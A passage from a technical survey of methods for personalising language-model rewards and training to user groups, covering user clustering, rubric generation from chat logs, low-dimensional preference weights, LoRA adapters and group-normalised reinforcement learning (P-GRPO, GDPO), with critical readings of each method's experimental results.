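PREC then alternates between assigning users to groups and training reward models, much as in the example above. It calculates each user's probability of belonging to each group. With the starting models and two equally common groups, Ivo would have a 43% chance of belonging to group 1 and a 57% chance of belonging to group 2. PREC assigns each user to their most likely group. The user's labels count in full when training that group's reward model and at 5% weight when training every other group's.

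This "leak" means that no reward model depends entirely on one or two people. It matters most in small groups. In a population of 30, the 28 people outside a group of two have a combined weight of 28 × 0.05 = 1.4, which is 41% of the total. For a group of six, outsiders make up 17%. The leak makes a small group's reward model more stable partly by pulling it towards everyone else's preferences, which is a drawback if the group's members really do want something different.

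All the users in the PREC experiments were simulated. Each of 30 scripted users had three weights, for example on stability, keeping direction and holding a target speed, and marked a movement as good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The researchers could therefore check the groups against the users' true preferences, which is impossible with real people. They gave each user 50 labels in each of four simulated walking or running tasks and computed silhouette scores from the true weights:

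| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| A separate model for each user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| K-means on the movements each user liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| K-means on weights estimated from the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Learning the groups and rewards together made little difference with two groups, but with five, PREC scored twice as high as the best alternative, even though that alternative had been told which three features the users cared about. This is probably because the other methods describe each user separately before grouping them, and 50 labels per person are too few to do this accurately. A rough description of each user may be enough to separate two groups, but not five.

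The researchers then tested whether the groups led to better robot behaviour. They trained a controller for each group and scored its movements using each simulated user's own weights. With 50 or 100 labels per user, controllers for three or five groups generally did better than one controller for everybody or one for each user. This held for both the average user and the worst-off 30%, and largely persisted when they corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Removing the leak lowered the average score only slightly (from 0.577 to 0.551 in one task), but lowered the worst-off users' score in that task from 0.481 to 0.364.

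The advantage of groups over individual controllers depends on how much feedback there is. In one task, groups did much better than individual controllers with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500, individual controllers had the highest average score. This fits the trade-off that Park and colleagues describe. The crossover point could be very different for chatbots, since preferences about text surely involve more than three weights.

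### Linking similar users without fixing the number of groups

Instead of choosing K, a developer can choose how similar two people must be before they share data. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* does this for feedback that has already been collected. It first estimates each user's weights from that user's comparisons alone, along with a margin of error. It then links two users if

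distance between their estimated weights < γ̂ − α × (sum of their margins of error)

The developer chooses the threshold γ̂ and the caution factor α, which is at least 1. Suppose both are 1 and two users' estimated weights are 0.3 apart. If each user's margin is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.6 and the method links them. If each margin is 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the method keeps them separate, even though their estimates are just as close.

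Park and colleagues' method would put Ivo in a group after two comparisons, whereas this one would probably leave Ivo ungrouped. That avoids a bad guess, but the people with the least data get no help from a group. Because this method starts with individual estimates, it also depends on the step that was unreliable with sparse labels in the PREC experiments.

To serve a particular user, the method pools that user's comparisons with those of everyone directly linked to them, then fits the weights again. The paper proves that the resulting loss is at most of the order of

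√d × (1 + γ̂√W) / √λ

where d is the number of weights per user, W is the number of pooled comparisons from people whose true preferences differ from the user's, and λ measures how much the pooled data reveals about whichever preference it covers worst. Raising γ̂ brings in more data, which increases λ and reduces noise, but it also lets in more of the wrong people. With γ̂ at 0.1, a hundred comparisons from such people double the bound if λ stays the same. If γ̂ is no larger than the smallest true difference between groups, W is zero with high probability, but developers would rarely know that difference.

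Unlike the theorem about K groups, this bound improves when more like-minded people contribute. It also requires no minimum coverage of every preference, but it is weak when coverage is poor. For example, if a user and their neighbours have only compared answers that differ in length, more comparisons of the same kind provide no information about their preferences on tone.

When developers can ask the user for more feedback, the paper proposes choosing comparisons that fill such gaps. At each step, the method picks the pair of answers that would add the most information about the preference the existing data covers worst. When the data covers one preference much less well than the others, one such comparison can improve the guarantee as much as d ordinary ones.

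The paper tests both methods on simulated users and on real ones. The simulated data had 40 users in eight groups, with small differences inside each group. On average, linking users reduced the loss by 95% compared with pooling everyone, by 88% compared with K-means, and by just 3% compared with using each user's data alone. The comparison with K-means isn't quite fair, because the researchers set its number of groups to the square root of the number of users, which is about six rather than the actual eight.

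The real users were again the Reddit labellers, this time about 40 people with more than 1,000 comparisons each. Here linking reduced the loss by 61% relative to K-means, 83% relative to pooling and 86% relative to individual data. Oddly, the advantage over individual data was small when groups were built into the data, but large here, where nobody knows whether groups exist. The measure of success may partly explain this. Nobody knows the best possible model for a real person, so the researchers estimated it from the full dataset and measured how close each method came to that estimate. A loss near zero therefore means agreement with another fitted model, and doesn't show that the labellers would have been happier with the results.

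Choosing the extra comparisons carefully also helped. The researchers started with 20% of the data and added 500 comparisons for the target user. With the Reddit data, the final loss was 58% lower than when they picked the extra pairs at random, and 88% lower than with a method that chose pairs carefully but had no earlier data. For simulated users, it was 18% and 59% lower, respectively. Few chatbot users would answer 500 extra questions, but a handful of well-chosen comparisons may help more than a larger number of random ones.

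## How does a system learn what each group wants?

Once a developer has sorted users into groups, the system needs a record of what each group wants. The record covers alignment dimensions, which are the ways preferred answers differ, such as brevity, technical depth or deference to tradition. It can be written instructions, such as "explain each step before giving the code", or numbers that set how much each dimension counts towards the reward.

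### Writing rubrics from conversation logs

In *Group Preference Alignment* (2025), Mondal, Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland derive written instructions from ordinary chatbot logs. Users often react to an answer in their next message, for example by thanking the chatbot or complaining. GPT-4o labels each of these messages as showing satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, using categories that Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced in *WildFeedback*. When a user seems pleased or annoyed, a language model writes down what they were trying to do, what they expected, and why the answer pleased or frustrated them.

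The method then compares two groups doing the same type of task, such as novices and experts debugging code. A language model compares a batch of explanations from each group, lists the aspects on which they differ, and rates each difference from 1 (none observed) to 5 (stark). It repeats this with more batches, revising the list each time. Aspects rated above a threshold go into a rubric, a written list of what each group wants in that type of task.

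Suppose novices complain about unexplained commands, experts complain about long introductions, and both groups say thank you for working code. The language model might rate "step-by-step explanation" at 4 and "working code" at 1. With a threshold of 3, the rubric would include explanations for novices and brevity for experts, but not working code, because both groups want it.

If no difference passes the threshold, the rubric is empty and the system doesn't customise its answers for that task. This is an important safeguard. K-means lacks it, and so do separate reward models, since even those trained on two random halves of the same population will differ slightly by chance. Mondal and colleagues checked the safeguard by randomly flipping the expert and novice labels. The number of valid rubric items fell sharply, often to zero, as it should when the groups no longer differ. However, they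 used an automated prompt to decide which items were valid.

A developer can use the rubrics in two ways. The first, which takes fewer resources, is to classify each user's group and task, then add the matching rubric to the prompt. The second is to create training pairs. When a logged answer pleased the user, a language model writes a worse version that follows the other group's rubric. When an answer displeased the user, the language model writes a better version that follows the rubric of the user's own group. The developer then uses DPO to train a separate model for each group on these pairs.

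In each group's training pairs, whatever the other group likes counts as a fault. Novices who want explanations may not mind technical vocabulary, but if the experts' rubric includes it, the novices' model learns to avoid it. The two models could therefore differ more than their users do.

Mondal and colleagues used GPT-4o to label programming conversations as expert or novice, and for creative writing they grouped users by country, the United States or China. The expertise labels agreed well with the first author's own on about 100 conversations (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the labels apply to conversations, so the same person could be labelled an expert in one and a novice in another. Neither grouping came from clustering, but the method needs only two sets of users, or one set and everybody else, so a developer could apply it to clusters found from queries or feedback.

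### Do the rubrics help?

The tests used programming conversations from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and creative-writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. GPT-4o imagined itself as a member of the group and chose between two answers. The rubric methods faced the unmodified model, Llama 3 8B, and the same model with criteria that it had guessed for the group without seeing any logs. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the rubric method won and lost, and the remainder are ties:

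| Group | Rubric in prompt v. unmodified | Rubric in prompt v. guessed criteria | Rubric training v. unmodified | Rubric training v. guessed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, novices | 65.8 / 25.0 | 56.4 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 25.9 | 66.9 / 32.2 |
| Copilot, experts | 57.1 / 42.0 | 57.4 / 41.5 | 53.2 / 40.6 | 59.7 / 39.8 |
| WildChat, United States | 45.5 / 53.5 | 67.0 / 31.0 | 55.0 / 26.5 | 85.0 / 14.5 |
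| WildChat, China | 58.5 / 23.9 | 52.1 / 32.3 | 55.2 / 20.8 | 28.2 / 54.9 |

The rubric methods won 14 of these 16 comparisons. The comparisons with guessed criteria test whether the logs contain anything the model couldn't have made up from stereotypes about the group. The logs mostly do, but the model trained on Chinese users' conversations lost badly to the guessed criteria. Mondal and colleagues had only 800 conversations from China, compared with 8,000 from the United States, and conclude that prompting is the better choice when data is scarce.

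They also suggest that the unmodified model already suits experts and Americans, which would leave less room for improvement. With another base model, Gemma, adding the rubric to the prompt made answers for Copilot experts slightly worse (44.9% won, 54.3% lost). In education, the same approach beat the unmodified Llama model by only about 53% to 47%.

The main weakness of these results is that the same model, GPT-4o, inferred who was satisfied, wrote the rubrics, and judged the answers while playing a novice. If GPT-4o is wrong about what novices want, the rubrics and the judgments may well contain the same error. A second test relied less on role-play. GPT-4o received a real answer and the complaint that followed it, then picked whichever of two new answers was different enough to have avoided the complaint. The prompt with the rubric won 69.6% of about 100 comparisons with the unmodified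 model, though an answer can differ from a bad one without being good. In the version published in November 2025, Mondal and colleagues report that human evaluations also found better alignment with the groups.

### Rewards as weighted sums

The numerical approach scores every answer on the same dimensions and lets each group weight them differently. With three dimensions, the reward for group g is

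r_g(answer) = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × technical depth + w₃ × explanation

Suppose someone asks how to repair a failed software installation. Answer A is a single command with some advanced options, and answer B is a patient walk-through. The scores and weights here are invented:

| | Brevity | Technical depth | Explanation | Reward for experts | Reward for novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
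| Novices' weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | | |
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The experts' rewards differ by 1.2 in favor of A, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that experts choose A 77% of the time. For novices the gap is 1.6 in favor of B, and the formula predicts that they choose A 17% of the time. The groups differ only in how much they care about how brief or technical an answer is, so adding another group takes three more numbers.

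### Learning the weights from a few choices

Developers usually learn the dimensions from people's choices rather than setting them by hand. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a shared scoring network together with every user's weights. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a person's unknown preferences using other people with overlapping tastes. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the same structure. Both methods fit weights to individuals, but a developer can instead fit one set of weights to a whole group's comparisons, as Park and colleagues do.

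When a new user or group arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only the newcomer's weights, so a few comparisons can be enough. In LoRe, each answer starts out as 4,096 numbers. With six shared dimensions, a newcomer needs six weights instead of the 4,096 that a separate reward model built directly on those numbers would need.

Some comparisons are more informative than others. In the example above, choosing B over A is 3.6 times as probable under the novices' weights as under the experts', so even one choice is useful evidence. If both groups were equally likely to choose B, the choice would give no evidence about which weights apply. PReF therefore shows the user the pair of answers whose predicted reward gap varies most across the weights that still fit the user's earlier choices. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones. Training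 a separate reward model for each simulated user took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance.

The same approach had some success with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, and estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. The personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. This may be because the system had learned its dimensions from simulated users with only seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour.

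PAL, another method that Bose and colleagues describe, gives each user an ideal point instead of a weight on each dimension. The closer an answer is to that point, the higher its reward. The ideal point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes. If one prototype wants 50 words, another wants 400, and a user is 75% the first and 25% the second, the user's ideal length is 137.5 words. An answer of 100 words then beats one of 200, but it also beats one of 20. A weighted sum can't express this with a single score for brevity, because a positive weight means that shorter is always better. (One version of PAL drops the distance and amounts to a weighted sum.)

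VPL represents a user's preferences with a hidden variable, a list of numbers that a network computes from the user's past comparisons. The reward model takes this list as an extra input when it scores an answer. A new user's list takes only one pass through the network, so there are no weights to fit for that user. The numbers needn't correspond to weights at all, because the reward model can learn to use them in any way.

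Bose and colleagues compared the methods on people whose feedback had played no part in training the shared network. The table shows how often each method picked the answer that the person had preferred:

| Data | Comparisons per new user | Pooled feedback | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
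| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Simulated users with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

The simulated result is the least informative because the researchers built the simulated users' preferences as weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over pooled feedback shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points when each training user supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, because the pooled model improved more than LoRe did.

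The gain of ten points on PRISM is large for about four comparisons per person. Shenfeld and colleagues considered the original PRISM data unsuitable for PReF because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. They instead had GPT-4o simulate the participants and make 50 judgements of each pair. LoRe doesn't need this overlap, but its dimensions are harder to check if no two people judged the same pair.

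It is also hard to say which of the older methods, VPL or PAL, is better. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, VPL scored 78% after five answers from a new user and 80% after twenty, while PAL rose from 56% to 61% and PReF from 77% to 85%. (They describe these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of how well the rewards predict choices in another.) In the LoRe comparison, PAL did better than VPL on both sets of real users. Each team ran its competitors' methods itself, and each team's own method did best. In both studies, VPL gained little from extra comparisons, which is a drawback for a system that keeps collecting them.

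### Allowing for uncertainty

A handful of comparisons leaves a lot of doubt about a user's weights, but LoRe and PReF each produce only a single best guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a bell curve, whose centre is the best guess and whose width shows how uncertain that guess is. Its method, VRF, estimates a curve from each comparison and combines them, giving narrower curves more influence. It then gives the user more weight on the shared preference styles closest to the combined curve.

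Suppose one comparison places a user at 0.8 on some scale with a variance of 0.04, and another places them at 0.2 with a variance of 0.16. VRF puts the user at 0.68, with a variance of 0.032. The combined variance is smaller than either original, even though the comparisons disagree, because the formula accounts for how certain each comparison looked on its own but not for whether they conflict. Conflict shows up only indirectly, if the user lands between several styles and the weights spread across them.

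VRF does use that spread. In the software example, A beats B by 3 on brevity and by 1 on technical depth, but loses by 3 on explanation. The experts' weighted average gap is 1.2, with a weighted variance, s², of 5.16. During training, VRF divides the average gap by √(1 + πs²/8), which reduces it to 0.69. The predicted chance that an expert chooses A falls from 77% to 67%, and the system learns less from a choice when the chosen option is better on some criteria and worse on others.

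Lee and colleagues report that VRF beat LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL on simulated users, the Reddit summaries and PRISM, for familiar and new users. Like VPL, VRF handles a new user in a single pass, but its shared styles also let users with little data benefit from patterns in other users' data.

### Ninety named dimensions

Developers can also name the dimensions in advance. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists 90, drawn from psychological theories such as the Big Five personality traits, earlier alignment research, and interest tags on social media. Each user is positive, negative or neutral on each dimension, which allows 3⁹⁰ (about 9 × 10⁴²) combinations. Hardly any two people would share a full pattern, so developers would have to choose a few dimensions to form groups from the list.

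AlignX, the accompanying dataset, has over 1.3 million examples, and most of the personal ones are built from Reddit. A language model rates how strongly each reply to a post expresses each dimension. The researchers then take two contrasting replies and label one as preferred. If the preferred reply shows more of a dimension than the other, the imagined user counts as positive on that dimension. To give this user a history, the researchers look for 16 similarly rated replies to other posts. Their two stated criteria don't require the same person to have written all 16, so many of the "users" may be composites.

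In one example, the parent of a ten-year-old with learning disabilities asks a forum for advice. GPT-4o favors a supportive reply, but the AlignX user prefers one that tells the parent to get professional help instead of expecting miracles from strangers. The labels include a negative direction for agreeableness, which is clear enough, but also a positive one for "communication style in social settings", and it's hard to know what having more of a communication style would mean.

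Models trained on AlignX gained an average of 17% in accuracy across four benchmarks. Given only two past interactions, they chose the preferred answer 54% of the time, while earlier methods chose it 51% of the time with 16. Guessing would give 50%, so inferring people's preferences from a few interactions still isn't easy, even with a dataset this large.

### Words or numbers?

A rubric is easier to inspect than a set of weights. Anyone can read that novices want each step explained, and a novice who disagrees can say so, but nobody can usefully object to a weight of 0.35 on dimension 4. However, weights specify how much brevity to give up for more explanation, while a rubric can include both and leave the tradeoff unclear.

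Rubrics and weighted sums also need different data. Mondal and colleagues wrote rubrics from ordinary conversations, in which nobody had to compare answers, and found that performance levelled off at about 1,000 examples. A new user of the rubrics needs only a group label. Weighted sums need comparisons that record who made them. Shenfeld and colleagues generated about 110,000 simulated judgements to learn their dimensions from the PRISM profiles, although a new user then needed only 10 to 20 comparisons. A company with plenty of logs but few ratings would find it much easier to start with rubrics.

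Learned dimensions have no names, and any name added later may be wrong, partly because different dimensions can produce the same rewards. Let b be an answer's score for brevity and e its score for explanation. The experts' reward includes 0.5b + 0.2e. With s = b + e and d = b − e as the dimensions instead, the same quantity is 0.35s + 0.15d. Every reward and predicted choice stays the same, so no amount of feedback can show which pair of dimensions is the real one. PReF penalises large weights, which limits how far the dimensions can stretch but still allows them to rotate.

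Shenfeld and colleagues named their dimensions by showing GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each. It suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble some of the attributes the researchers had given their simulated users. The match is encouraging, but they could check it only because they had chosen those attributes themselves. Real people's attributes aren't known in advance, and dimensions that usually occur together, such as formality and deference to authority, are easy to confuse.

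Rubrics can also misdescribe people, and a wrong rubric changes the model's answers because the model follows its words, whereas a wrong label on a learned dimension doesn't. A user who types "thanks" doesn't say why, so the language model supplies a reason. The rubrics for creative writing refer to "Western" and "Eastern" users, although the groups came from the United States and China. For continuing a story, they describe Americans as wanting structured, detailed script outlines and the Chinese as wanting something more imaginative and action-packed. The comparison between the United States and India produced almost the same sentence. Chinese and Indian users may share this preference, but GPT-4o may also be applying one generalization about how other countries differ from America. Readers can at least see this possible problem in the rubrics' wording.

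Some preferences may be hard to put into words. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UPSHIFT* that a written summary may cover only part of what a user repeatedly asks for. They record how a model's internal activity changes between its first answer and the one it gives after the user's feedback. They then average this change over many conversations and add it to the model's activity when it answers new questions. With 40 simulated users, the best version gained 241 Elo points over the unmodified model, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons. The method adapts the model to individuals, not groups, and produces no written description of their preferences that people could check.

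*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines words and numbers by training a reward model to write a short persona and a list of weighted criteria before it scores an answer. The model rewrites both for each situation, so it can account for a user who wants brevity while driving and something more expressive in a casual chat. To make its scores more reliable, it writes several sets of criteria for the user and averages the resulting scores. It then adds the average score from several similar users, found by clustering embeddings of the written preferences and adjusting the cluster centres to predict people's choices. Using both averages raised accuracy by about 3%. The two averages have equal weight, however much feedback the user has provided.

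## How can a model be trained for each group without the largest group dominating?

Training on pooled feedback favors the largest group. One remedy is to learn each group's rewards separately, which narrowed the gap between groups in a controlled experiment in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). For the language model itself, a developer can train a full model for each group, a small adapter for each group, or one model that reads a description of the user or group in its prompt.

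### Separate models, adapters or one model

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces

output = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

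*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of the size of its model, and gives an example in which each one takes up 2 gigabytes. The model would then take up about 200. For 20 groups, the three options compare as follows:

| | Storage for 20 groups | Feedback behind each group's version | What the groups share |
|---|---|---|---|
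| Separate models | 4,000 GB | The group's own | Only the starting model |
| One adapter per group | 240 GB | The group's own, on top of a common base | The base model |
| One model with the group in the prompt | 200 GB | Everyone's | All the weights |

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes the saving in the middle row as LoRA's main attraction for companies that serve many versions of a model. The saving matters less for groups than for individuals, because 20 adapters are easy to store. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* calculates that, for 1,024 individual users of a smaller model, private adapters take up 8.6 gigabytes, while a method that shares nearly everything takes up 0.15 gigabytes.

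A developer can either add BA to W in advance or keep it separate. Adding it in advance requires no extra computation per word, but that copy of the model then serves only one group. Keeping BA separate takes a little more arithmetic but lets requests from different groups share one base model. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) describes most designs as falling between these two. It also notes that some adapters are much more popular than others, so a server might keep the largest group's adapter loaded and fetch a small group's only when someone needs it. According to *Predictive-LoRA* (2025), fetching an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 to 45 milliseconds. Members of small groups would therefore wait slightly longer, but few would notice.

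Data is a more serious constraint than storage. *PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average user in a standard personalisation benchmark supplied about 48,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a whole task had over a million. The most active 10% of users supplied 85% of the data. The method therefore first fits one adapter to all users and freezes it, then fits group adapters to what the shared one missed, and finally adds an adapter for each individual. On a film-tagging task, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 70.1% with the group stage and to 74.7% with the individual stage. On a citation task, the group stage lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 66.3%.

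PROPER learns the groups during training by giving each user a mixture of the group adapters. It penalises similar mixtures between users, which stops everyone from relying on the same adapter. But the penalty also pushes users who want the same thing towards different mixtures.

Different users' adapters appear to have a lot in common. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* extracted 32 shared directions from one set of users' adapters and found that they accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters, compared with 0.8% for random directions. Private adapters each relearn much of the same material from one user's limited data.

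A single model avoids that waste, and small groups benefit from whatever they share with everyone else. But every update for the largest group also changes the weights that serve the smallest group. Much of the research on protecting minorities is about how to train such a model.

### Scoring an answer against the group's past

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The "group" in its name is a batch of answers, not a set of users. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

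advantage = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so an answer only has to score higher than the others in its batch to be reinforced.

Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple introduced Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO) in March 2026. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each user group's rewards, and uses these instead of the batch's mean and standard deviation. Updating them takes only three stored numbers per group, so the system doesn't have to store old rewards. Until a group has enough history, P-GRPO uses the batch's statistics.

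Suppose three answers earn rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The batch mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.082. The table shows the advantages under GRPO and under P-GRPO with two possible histories, both with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Reward | GRPO | P-GRPO, past mean 0.3 | P-GRPO, past mean 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.22 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 3 | −2 |

P-GRPO makes all three answers more likely for a group whose past rewards average 0.3, because they are all improvements, and less likely for a group whose past rewards average 0.8. GRPO treats the two cases identically.

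P-GRPO still trains one model and uses the group labels only to compute advantages. The model adapts its answers to each user because the prompt describes that user, for instance as a 25-to-34-year-old man who works as a programmer.

### Does GRPO favor the majority?

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's way of normalising rewards biases training towards dominant preferences and suppresses minority ones. Their own formulas give only limited support for this. They split the P-GRPO advantage into two parts:

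P-GRPO advantage = (σ_batch / σ_group) × GRPO advantage + (μ_batch − μ_group) / σ_group

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the batch and of the group's history. With a past mean of 0.3, the example gives 0.82 × (−1.22, 0 or 1.22) + 2, which is 1, 2 or 3.

All the answers in a GRPO batch are for the same user and the same prompt, so the majority's rewards don't affect the advantages calculated for a minority user, which are just as large as anyone else's. The majority still supplies more prompts, and so more updates, and P-GRPO doesn't change that.

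The added term, 2 in the example, is the same for every answer in the batch. The answers' probabilities can't all rise at once, so on average the term doesn't favor any of them, though it can make individual updates noisier. The scaling factor has a more systematic effect. GRPO gives the best answer the same weight whether it wins by 0.01 or 0.2, while P-GRPO gives it more weight when the difference is larger. Because σ_group also includes differences between prompts, a group whose prompts vary a lot in difficulty gets smaller updates. These effects don't depend on how many people are in the group.

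Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias with three groups whose answers pass a test 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. This shows that GRPO gives more weight to prompts of medium difficulty, but it doesn't show whether GRPO favors the largest group. P-GRPO doesn't correct this weighting once its history is accurate. For the 10% group, the history has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a pass gets an advantage of 3 and a fail gets −0.33. The average size is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.33, which is again 0.6.

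P-GRPO does help when every answer in a batch gets the same reward. GRPO gives no learning signal in that case because all the advantages are zero, but P-GRPO can still compare the batch with the group's history. With a 10% pass rate and eight answers per batch, all the rewards would be the same at least 43% of the time.

GRPO can disadvantage minorities if a developer puts different users' answers in the same batch. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) finds two sources of error in this case, the wrong mean and the wrong spread. If majority users' rewards average 0.7 and minority users' average 0.3, a 70/30 batch has a mean of 0.58. A minority user's answer that scores 0.4 is better than usual for that user, but it gets a negative advantage because it is below the batch mean. This objection to pooled batches is sound, but neither of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare uses them.

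### Predicting the next film

The main test is the film-prediction task described earlier, which uses profiles and viewing histories from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. The model gets nearly all of its reward for the right answer and the rest for the right format.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy alongside group disparity, the accuracy for the best-served group minus the accuracy for the worst-served one. Disparity ignores every group in between, and it also falls if the best-served group simply gets worse answers, so it means little without the accuracy. They compare P-GRPO with GRPO and with VPL, which infers a hidden description of each user from past choices. They also replaced some of the group labels with random ones:

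| Method | Accuracy | Group disparity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO, 10 groups | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, 25% of labels random | 75.2% | 11.7 |
| P-GRPO, 50% random | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| P-GRPO, 75% random | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| P-GRPO, all random | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| P-GRPO, one group | 73.0% | 10.1 |

P-GRPO kept 63% of its gain over GRPO when half of the group labels were random, so the groups don't have to be accurate for everyone to be useful. It also did as well with ten groups as with the 20 chosen using the silhouette score.

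The last two rows also roughly show how much the results vary by chance. If all the labels are random, every group's history should settle near the overall average, so the method should be nearly the same as having one group. Yet the two rows differ by one point in accuracy and 8.3 points in disparity. (A single group has no gap, so its disparity presumably comes from comparing the same demographic groups as the other rows.) By that standard, P-GRPO's 3.8-point lead in accuracy over GRPO is convincing, but its 0.4-point lead over VPL and its 1.2-point reduction in disparity relative to GRPO are not. VPL's disparity is about twice P-GRPO's, which is harder to attribute to chance, but this is a single comparison.

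The paper's main text gives lower accuracies, 63.79% for GRPO and 65.77% for P-GRPO, from a separate evaluation that increases the number of films to choose from. Both figures are for four films, the smallest number tested and the number used in training, so harder questions don't explain the lower scores. The model and dataset are also the same, so the two sets of results probably come from different training runs or test samples. This makes comparisons safer within each set than between them. P-GRPO leads in both sets, though by only 2 points in this one, and it stays ahead as the number of films grows.

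### Describing songs and writing reviews

In the other tests, the model writes text, and the reward measures how closely its output resembles a reference text. In one, the model describes the next song a user will play. In another, it writes book reviews like those on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. A third uses reviews by seven invented people, including a 13-year-old who loves pop and hates metal.

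P-GRPO usually did slightly better than GRPO. With the model Qwen3-8B, switching from GRPO to P-GRPO raised word overlap with the reference from 0.434 to 0.465 for songs, from 0.608 to 0.614 for Goodreads and from 0.608 to 0.627 for the invented reviewers. For songs and Goodreads, a measure based on longer word sequences fell very slightly. Two language-model judges preferred P-GRPO's book reviews 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the judge and the instructions, but its song descriptions only 50% to 56% of the time. Training barely affected general knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score on a broad exam changed by less than 0.1 points, and a smaller model's score fell by at most 0.6.

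Wang and colleagues had no user profiles for the Goodreads data, so they grouped reviews by star rating and prompted the model to write a review with that rating. These groups aren't really groups of people, since a reader who loved one novel and hated another would belong to two of them.

All of these tasks are recommendation or review writing, where a model's output can be checked against the film someone watched next or the review they wrote. There is no comparable reference for what a model should tell different people about abortion or religious duty, so P-GRPO's results don't show how well it would handle moral or political disagreement.

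### Matching the spread of views or protecting the worst-off

Sometimes a model can't tell which group a user belongs to, and then it has to divide its answers between them somehow. In the earlier example, 70% of users choose A nine times in ten and the other 30% choose B nine times in ten. This is how often each group would get the answer it would have chosen:

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Average | Gap (points) |
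|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 80 |
| Give A 70% of the time and B 30% | 66% | 34% | 56% | 32 |
| Give each half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Know the group and give its favorite | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), a method that resembles the 70/30 rule. GDPO trains a model to pick a belief first and then write an answer that expresses it. One part of the training teaches the model to pick each belief as often as it occurs in the group. The other part uses DPO to compare answers under one belief at a time, so that opposing preferences don't cancel out.

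On survey questions answered by Americans, GDPO reduced the distance between the model's distribution of beliefs and the respondents' to 0.068, compared with 0.122 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.352 for DPO, where 0 is a perfect match. In one example, the GDPO model answered that the European Union had done a very bad job on climate change, a view held by 8% of respondents.

This suits a researcher who wants a model to reproduce the range of opinion in a country. It suits an individual user less well, because the view they get depends partly on chance. GDPO also works within one group, and Yao and colleagues say that different groups need separate models. In the P-GRPO experiments, GDPO scored below GRPO on most of the text measures, for example 0.499 against 0.608 on Goodreads word overlap, but those tests reward matching one particular text, which GDPO isn't meant to do.

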